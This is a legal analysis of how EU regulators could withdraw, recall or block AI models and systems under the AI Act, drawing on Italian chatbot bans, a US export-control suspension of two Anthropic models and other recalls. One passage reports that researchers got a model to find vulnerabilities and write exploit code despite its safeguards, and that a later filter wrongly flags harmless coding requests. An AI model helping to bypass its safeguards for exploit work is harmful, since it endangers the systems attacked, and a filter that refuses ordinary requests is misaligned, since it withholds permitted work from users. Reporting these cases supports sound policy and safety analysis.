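The cap on fines could make refusal profitable. Suppose the Helsinki company has a turnover of €2 billion and earns €400 million a year from its model in the EU. If it ignored a request to withdraw the model, the fine could not exceed €60 million, so refusing would cost less than complying. If the company kept refusing, the Commission could try to fine it again, but would first have to send new preliminary findings and hear the company. But if the company ignored an order to recall its chatbot, the AI Office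 could charge it a penalty for each day it failed to comply.

### Acting without the provider

An authority does not always need the provider's cooperation. If the Lyon company refused to withdraw its CV program, the French authority could order the dealer to stop selling the installed version and tell employers to take it out of service. Once the high-risk rules apply, importers and distributors that breach their own duties will risk the same fine as the provider, €15 million or 3 percent.

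For online sales, where there is no dealer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) lets authorities first require the removal of online content that refers to the product, or a warning to anyone who opens the page. If that fails, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the website or app.

Legislators wrote this power with goods in mind, for cases such as a web shop advertising a dangerous toy. The Antwerp company's product is the website itself. The Dutch authority could first have advertisements and app store listings removed, and then require Dutch internet providers to block the site. It would not need help from Belgium, which does not yet have an authority of its own, but the block would cover only the Netherlands.

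Authorities can use this power only when no other effective means would eliminate a serious risk. They must also respect national rules on freedom of expression, and some countries may require a court's approval. Blocking a chatbot merely because it lacks a label would be hard to justify.

The AI Office has the same power over the systems it supervises, so access to the Helsinki company's chatbot could be restricted. Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Commission an equivalent power over models.

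### A model provider outside the EU

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are. Suppose a company in Toronto rents its model to European firms from servers in Canada and ignores a request to withdraw it.

The company should already have an authorised representative in the EU, because Article 54 requires it to appoint one before it places a model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). Providers of most open-source models are exempt.

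The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. The Toronto company therefore could not easily claim that it never received the request. A representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the rules must resign and tell the Office why.

The representative cannot withdraw the model, because it does not control the servers. It is also hard to fine, because Article 101 covers only providers, and the fines for representatives in Article 99 concern those who represent providers of high-risk systems. If the representative resigned and the provider did not replace it, the provider would also breach Article 54. The Commission could then request that the provider appoint a new one, but a provider that had ignored one request might well ignore another.

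The Commission could still fine the Toronto company. Its fines are enforceable in the member states, so it could try to collect from the company's bank accounts or other assets there. Courts outside the EU do not normally enforce another government's fines, so a company with no assets in the EU might never pay. The Commission also cannot switch off servers in Canada or order the company's European customers to stop using the model. National authorities could act against those customers' products, but only if the products themselves gave grounds for an order.

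The threat therefore works best against companies with large European businesses. These include most of the best-known model providers, which have offices, staff and paying customers in the EU.

### The right to be heard

A company should have a chance to correct an authority's mistake before an order takes effect. Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 gives the company at least 10 working days to be heard, but in urgent cases the hearing comes after the order. The regulation sets no deadline for the review that follows, and the reviewers may be the officials who made the mistake.

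Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model*, extends these rights to model providers, with the necessary adaptations. Article 18 refers to a "measure, decision or order", so the Commission might argue that a mere request to withdraw a model does not require a hearing. But the recital reproduced by Springlex mentions withdrawing and recalling models, then immediately presents these rights as a safeguard. The Helsinki company should therefore have its 10 working days unless the matter is urgent.

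Companies whose systems fall under the AI Office have further protection. Before the Office finds that a company has broken the Act, it must send the company preliminary findings that explain what measures it is considering. The company can then dispute the facts and argue for a milder measure.

### Reasons, proportionality and secrecy

Every order must state its "exact grounds", how the company can challenge it, and the deadline for doing so. If the French authority wrote only that the CV program was biased, the Lyon company would not know what to correct or what to dispute in court. The authority should name the requirement that the program fails to meet and explain how it fails.

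The order must also be proportionate to the harm. If disabling the scoring function would remove the bias, a recall of the whole program would be hard to defend. But under the 2019 regulation, an authority can require warnings or set conditions for sale only if the product is a risk in certain circumstances or to certain users. It could not settle for a warning label on a program that is unsafe for everyone.

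Authorities must protect trade secrets, such as the details of how the program ranks applicants, but they must also tell the public when they have a product withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office must publish its non-compliance decisions, including the company's name and any penalty. A court can later annul a mistaken decision, but the company may still lose customers who read about it.

### The rules for fining model providers

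The European Commission adopted its implementing regulation on 20 July 2026. The regulation requires the Commission to send a model provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can fine the provider. The draft allowed only 14 days, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.

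Once it has the findings, the company can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full versions but may not show them to the company. This could make errors harder to find. If the Commission relied on a flawed test of the Helsinki model, the company's own engineers would be best placed to notice, but they might see only part of the test report.

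The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for instance if a provider breaks a binding commitment.

These safeguards apply to fines but not to requests to withdraw a model, so a provider has more detailed rights when it faces a €60 million fine than when it stands to lose €400 million a year in sales. The urgent power to keep a model off the market is of doubtful legality and also has no hearing procedure of its own. Article 94 should fill that gap, but it allows the hearing to take place after the power has been used.

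### Which court?

A company can challenge a national order in the courts of the country that issued it, under that country's procedure. It can challenge a Commission decision, including one by the AI Office, in the EU courts in Luxembourg, normally within two months. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that those courts can review all Commission decisions under the Act.

An EU-wide ban can involve both national and EU courts. If Spain objects to the French ban on the CV program and the Commission upholds the ban, the Lyon company would have to challenge the French order in France and the Commission's decision in Luxembourg, because a French court cannot annul a Commission decision. If no country objects, there is no Commission decision to challenge, and the company may have to fight separate measures in Spain, Poland and elsewhere. The Act does not specify what happens to those measures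 if a French court annuls the original ban.

The EU courts have more control over penalties than over withdrawals. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine or periodic penalty. They can annul an unlawful withdrawal decision but cannot replace it with a milder one, and they usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions.

### Does the order apply in the meantime?

A challenge in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a decision. The company has to ask for a suspension and show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious, irreparable harm before the judgment. The court also weighs the company's interests against the public's.

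Lost sales rarely count as irreparable, because money can make up for them later. A company whose only product is the banned chatbot might succeed by showing that it would go bankrupt before then. A large provider with many products would find this much harder, even if its losses were greater.

National courts apply their own tests. In France, an administrative judge can suspend an order if the matter is urgent and there is serious doubt that the order is lawful. The Lyon company might get its program back on sale within weeks if the authority's evidence were weak.

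The Act does not provide compensation for a mistaken order. A company could claim damages under general EU or national law. Under EU law, it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach, and an honest mistake about a difficult technical question may not qualify.

### Can a provider challenge an Article 93 request?

The EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, not recommendations. The Commission could argue that the word "request" in Article 93 means the measure is not binding and so cannot be reviewed, and that the company can go to court if it is fined.

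The argument that a provider can challenge the request is stronger, because a provider that refuses risks a fine. Under the Omnibus, when the AI Office asks for information about AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple request" but must answer a request made "by decision", which it can challenge in court. A request to withdraw a model looks much more like a request made by decision. The Commission's implementing regulation also refers to a "decision requesting access" to a model, so a request can take the form of a decision.

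If the Helsinki company had to wait for a fine before challenging the request, it would have to disobey to get a hearing in court. A court would probably not accept this, because EU law guarantees an effective remedy. But no court has ruled on the question, so a careful provider would bring its case within two months of the request rather than count on challenging it later.

### Would US trade pressure stop the Commission?

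The legal powers may matter little if the Commission is afraid to use them. Many of the leading model providers are American, and a withdrawal would cost them far more than a routine information request. The argument is that the US government would respond to a withdrawal order with tariffs or other sanctions, and that the Commission, to avoid a trade dispute, would settle for promises from the providers.

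US pressure on governments that regulate American technology companies is well documented. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that raised the prospect of tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules aimed at these companies. That August, he threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes and regulations that he considered discriminatory. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the United States imposed visa bans on the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four other Europeans.

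But the Commission kept issuing fines. In April 2025, two months after the memorandum, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the EU's law on digital markets. In September, it fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, and three months later it fined X. The reported plans for proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that it is willing to enforce the AI Act too. So do the August requests for information, which Mondaq takes as a sign that the Commission is willing to scrutinise providers.

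This record suggests that trade pressure has not stopped the Commission from acting against American companies, though it may have made the fines smaller or later. The record is weaker evidence about withdrawals, because none of those fines took a product away from European users. Withdrawing a leading American model would disrupt thousands of European businesses that built on it, and their complaints might deter the Commission more than the threat of tariffs does.

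The US government would also find it harder to object in principle if the EU restricted a model for safety reasons, because a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models. It could still object to a particular case.

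## What would an order stop in practice?

An order can shut down a web service within hours if the provider complies. It is less effective against installed software, because stopping copies without an internet connection depends on the customers who hold them. It cannot bring back model weights that people have already downloaded.

No order under the AI Act is publicly known yet, so the evidence comes from cases under other laws, mainly data protection law in Italy and export control and product safety law in the United States.

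| How the product reaches its users | What the provider can do alone | Who else may have to act | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website or API | Close accounts and refuse requests | Usually nobody | Results that users have already saved |
| Software installed at a deployer | Stop sales; disable copies that check a licence or accept remote updates | Deployers with offline copies | Copies that deployers keep or restore from a backup |
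| Model inside another company's product | End access to a model on its own servers | Companies that hold their own copy | Products that can switch to another model |
| Openly published weights | Delete its own download page; stop selling access | Hosting sites, cloud companies and everyone with a copy | Every copy already downloaded |

### Websites that went dark in Italy

Between 2023 and 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued urgent orders against three chatbots under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That provision lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a complete limit has much the same effect as switching the service off.

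The first order concerned Replika, a companion chatbot from the US company Luka that users can set up as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Press tests had found that it gave children unsuitable replies, and the authority confirmed that it asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the limit took effect as soon as Luka received the order and covered only users in Italy. The authority's president issued the order alone because the matter was urgent.

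Luka blocked the app and website for people in Italy. It asked the authority to lift the order in March and again in April, and put its case at a hearing on 31 May. On 22 June the authority suspended the order on six conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, an age check at registration, and a waiting period to stop rejected children from trying again with a different date of birth. But Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that on 14 July Luka still described the Italian relaunch as upcoming, so Replika was unavailable in Italy for more than five months.

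Garante privacy's *AI* (2025) announced a €5 million fine after Luka had met the conditions, and Luka challenged the fine in court. The regulator also found that Replika's age checks still had gaps, nearly two years after the regulator had agreed to let the service return.

Luka argued that the Dutch authority should have handled the case because the company had staff in the Netherlands. The Garante found no evidence of a Dutch office and kept the case. This argument would not help a provider under Article 79 of the AI Act, because any national authority can act on its own market.

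The order against ChatGPT followed on 30 March 2023 and used the same provision, as Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) confirms. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2023). In April the authority told the company what it had to do by the end of the month to resume the service. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists a privacy notice, an age question for users, a way for people to have false statements about them corrected or erased, and a right to object to the use of their data for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the shutdown. Some conditions had later deadlines, such as a full age verification system by the end of September.

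The shutdown affected one product. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, stayed available in Italy.

These cases show that a foreign company can quickly switch off a chatbot in one country, and that an authority can obtain changes by making them a condition of the chatbot's return. Both companies cooperated, so the cases provide little evidence of what would happen if a provider refused. The changes were also fairly easy to make. OpenAI could write a privacy notice in days, but the Lyon company might need months to remove a bias from its CV program.

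### A model withdrawn worldwide

The closest example of a model withdrawal is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models covered by the US order of June 2026.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

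The directive arrived at 5:21 pm US Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). About seven hours later, Kahn reported that both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive did not itself require a general shutdown.

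The Commerce Department acted by letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that officials used an "is informed" requirement, which lets them tell a single company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export something. The officials cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

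It is doubtful whether those rules cover a model that stays on the company's servers, since users receive answers but never see the weights. Harvard Law Review notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on this ground. The department could answer that foreign rivals can train their own models on large numbers of replies. After the suit was filed, the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

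A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested weaker models and says they could do the same, though the company had an interest in that result. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and offered the government earlier access to future models.

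Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June that ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

Users therefore lost Fable 5 for almost 19 days but kept Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 returned with a new, more restrictive filter, which Anthropic acknowledges flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

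The case shows that a provider can remove a hosted model worldwide in an evening, and that an order about one group of users can cut off all users. An EU order would be less likely to cut off everyone, because a company can estimate a user's location from their internet address, but not their nationality. In 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy without cutting off users elsewhere.

The case is a poor guide to how the Commission would act. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An order under the AI Act must state its exact grounds, and the company normally gets a hearing first. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few businesses can have depended on it. Withdrawing a model after a year on the market would probably cause much more disruption.

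### Companies that built on the model

Suppose the Lyon company redesigns its CV program so that the Helsinki company's model reads the applications, and the Commission then has that model withdrawn and recalled. If the model runs on servers in Helsinki, the program stops reading CVs when access ends. Employers in Lille and Gdańsk lose their hiring tool even though no authority has found a fault in it.

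A company may not know that it depends on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to business customers, recommends checking model names, aliases and routing rules, because a program may call a model under another name or through a supplier's product. Some programs switch automatically to a second model when the first stops answering. This keeps the service running, but pharmacies using the Vienna chatbot could then get medical answers from a model that nobody has tested for that purpose.

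The Lyon company could connect its program to a different model in an afternoon, but the new model would rank applicants differently. Greenberg Traurig warns that customers may have to repeat their own validation and check contracts and sector rules before they switch.

The AI Act could add to the delay. Once the high-risk rules apply, replacing the model in a hiring program would probably count as a substantial modification, so the Lyon company would have to repeat its conformity assessment before selling the changed version. That might take weeks, or longer for a biometric system that an outside body has to test.

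A company could prepare for this by testing a backup model and including it in its initial assessment. That would cost more, but the company could then switch models without a new assessment, because a planned change is not a substantial modification.

An older program could also lose its exemption from the high-risk rules, because replacing a withdrawn model could count as a significant design change. The company would then have to comply in full because of a fault in another company's product.

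The Commission can limit the disruption an order causes when it decides what to request. It could stop new sales at once but give existing customers a month to switch, or it could restrict only the dangerous function. A month would be hard to justify if the Helsinki model explained how to make nerve agents, but for a problem that develops slowly, the delay would spare hundreds of businesses a sudden shutdown.

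### Software that customers have installed

A provider of installed software needs some way to reach each copy. A car manufacturer, for example, can change the software in a customer's car if the car has an internet connection.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over Autopilot, its driver assistance system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had investigated for more than two years whether the system did enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla filed the recall under federal vehicle safety law, although it did not agree with the agency's analysis. Tesla sent the cars a software update with more warnings to inattentive drivers, so owners did not have to visit a garage.

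Tesla's "recall" of Autopilot was an update that left the system in customers' cars. Under the AI Act, such an update would count as bringing the system into conformity. A recall in the Act's sense would have meant disabling Autopilot, which Tesla could presumably have done through the connection it used to send the update.

In April 2024, after further crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The case shows that a provider can reach very many installed copies quickly, but the authority still has to check that the fix works and that customers cannot undo it.

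The Tesla comparison is less useful for ordinary office software. Tesla knows which cars it has built and keeps a connection to most of them. The Lyon company, however, may have sold its program through a dealer to an employer that runs it on a server with no internet access. That employer would have to remove the program itself, and restoring an old backup could bring it back a year later.

The evidence is more systematic for AI in medicine. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by November 2024. It links 60 of them, or 6.3 percent, to 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

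The early recalls suggest that testing before sale misses faults that show up soon afterwards, which supports the AI Act's requirement to monitor systems in use. But the 6.3 percent is not an estimate of how many AI systems would be recalled under the Act. The FDA counts a correction as a recall, so the figures include software that a company repaired and left in the hospital. Companies start most of these recalls themselves. Some of the faults may also have been unrelated to the AI, since a scanner contains many other parts.

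A low rate could equally mean that hospitals overlook faults. The study can count only the problems that somebody noticed and reported.

*Software-Related Recalls of Health Information Technology and Other Medical Devices* (Ronquillo and Zuckerman, 2017) reports that 627 software devices were recalled in the United States from 2011 to 2015, only 12 of them in the FDA's most serious class. If recalls under the AI Act follow a similar pattern, most will be repairs, and few will leave customers without the product.

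### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer then has no technical control over the copies, because the weights are a file of numbers that works without contacting the developer. It can't disable a copy by closing an account or cancelling a licence key. A developer could add a licence check to the software that runs the model, but users could run the weights with other software. Developers usually don't know who has a copy either, because people pass copies on.

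Italy's 2025 order against DeepSeek shows the difference between a chatbot and its weights. The Chinese company offered a free app and had published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January. On 28 January, the Garante asked how DeepSeek handled Italian users' data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. On 30 January, the Garante ordered an immediate limit on processing Italian users' data, again under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR.

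People in Italy could reportedly still use DeepSeek's website and copies of the app they had already installed. The app stores were easier for regulators to reach than the company, but removing an app from a store stops only new downloads. DeepSeek did not negotiate a return as OpenAI had, and no agreement to lift the order is publicly known. The case is the best available evidence of what happens when a provider outside the EU denies that the law applies to it.

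The order concerned the personal data of people using DeepSeek's own service, so it did not cover the model's weights. Microsoft had added R1 to its Azure cloud service the day before. A company in Milan could therefore use the same model without sending anything to China, which may have been a better outcome for privacy. But the order would have achieved little if the model itself had been dangerous.

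The Commission could go further with a request under Article 93 of the AI Act, asking the developer to delete its official download pages, stop selling access to the model in the EU, stop publishing new versions, and warn known users about the fault. These steps would make the model harder to find and leave it without repairs, but they would not remove existing copies.

Deleting a model's download page can disrupt programs that rely on it. In August 2024, the company Runway voluntarily removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model, from its page on the hosting site Hugging Face. Programs that fetched the model from that address stopped working until their developers changed the address. The model remained available because other users had already uploaded copies.

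The Commission would have trouble removing copies of a model hosted on other sites. Article 93 lets it make requests only to the model's provider, and a site that merely hosts someone else's model is not normally its provider. The Commission would have to ask the host to cooperate or rely on another law, such as the Digital Services Act if the content is illegal.

Authorities can still act against products that contain the weights. If the Antwerp company ran its undressing website on a downloaded model, the Dutch authority could order the website off the market in the usual way. Giving the program away under an open-source licence would not exempt the company, because the Act's exemption for open-source AI systems excludes those that are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions or transparency duties. A recall would not cover copies that people run at home for private purposes.

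The effect of an order also depends on the model's size. The full version of R1 needs a server with several expensive processors, so most people have to rent access from a cloud company. If authorities could get those companies to stop offering a model of that size, most users would lose access to it, but a criminal group or a foreign government with its own servers would not. Stopping the commercial supply of a small image model would do much less, because it can run on a gaming computer.

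### Users and services outside the EU

An order under the AI Act concerns the EU market, so a provider can obey it and keep serving the rest of the world. Providers of online services usually do this by geoblocking, which means refusing connections from internet addresses in the EU. Users can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a country outside the EU.

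Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that some people will try to get around a block. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Google searches for tools to bypass the block rose in Italy after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They also compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. They attribute the recovery to users finding ways around the ban.

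Later results from the same economists make that explanation less certain. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they studied more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. The recovery in the first study therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most people had found a way back to ChatGPT. There is stronger evidence that some people looked for a way back, but it doesn't show how many succeeded.

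A business in the EU is still bound by the law if it uses a VPN to reach a withdrawn system. An employer in Kraków that reached a withdrawn hiring tool this way, for example, would still be a deployer in the EU, and the Polish authority could order it to stop. It would be hard to argue that the provider still supplies the EU market if it blocks EU addresses and refuses European customers, but a provider that tells its former customers which VPN to buy is probably still supplying that market.

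Businesses can also keep using a withdrawn system through a company abroad. Suppose the Lyon employer sends its applications to a recruitment agency in Casablanca, which ranks them with the withdrawn program and returns a shortlist. The Act covers the agency because it intends the shortlist for use in the EU. But a withdrawal does not stop the agency from using the program, because the program never enters the EU market. The French authority also has no direct way to enforce an order in Morocco. The authority could investigate the employer, which might reply that it bought a shortlist and never used the program.

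An undressing website can cause harm in the EU from abroad in the same way. A person in Brussels could send a classmate's photograph to a friend in a country where the website still works, and receive the finished image by email. An order against the website would not delete that image, or the ones that users had already saved. The people shown would have to use other laws to get the images taken down.
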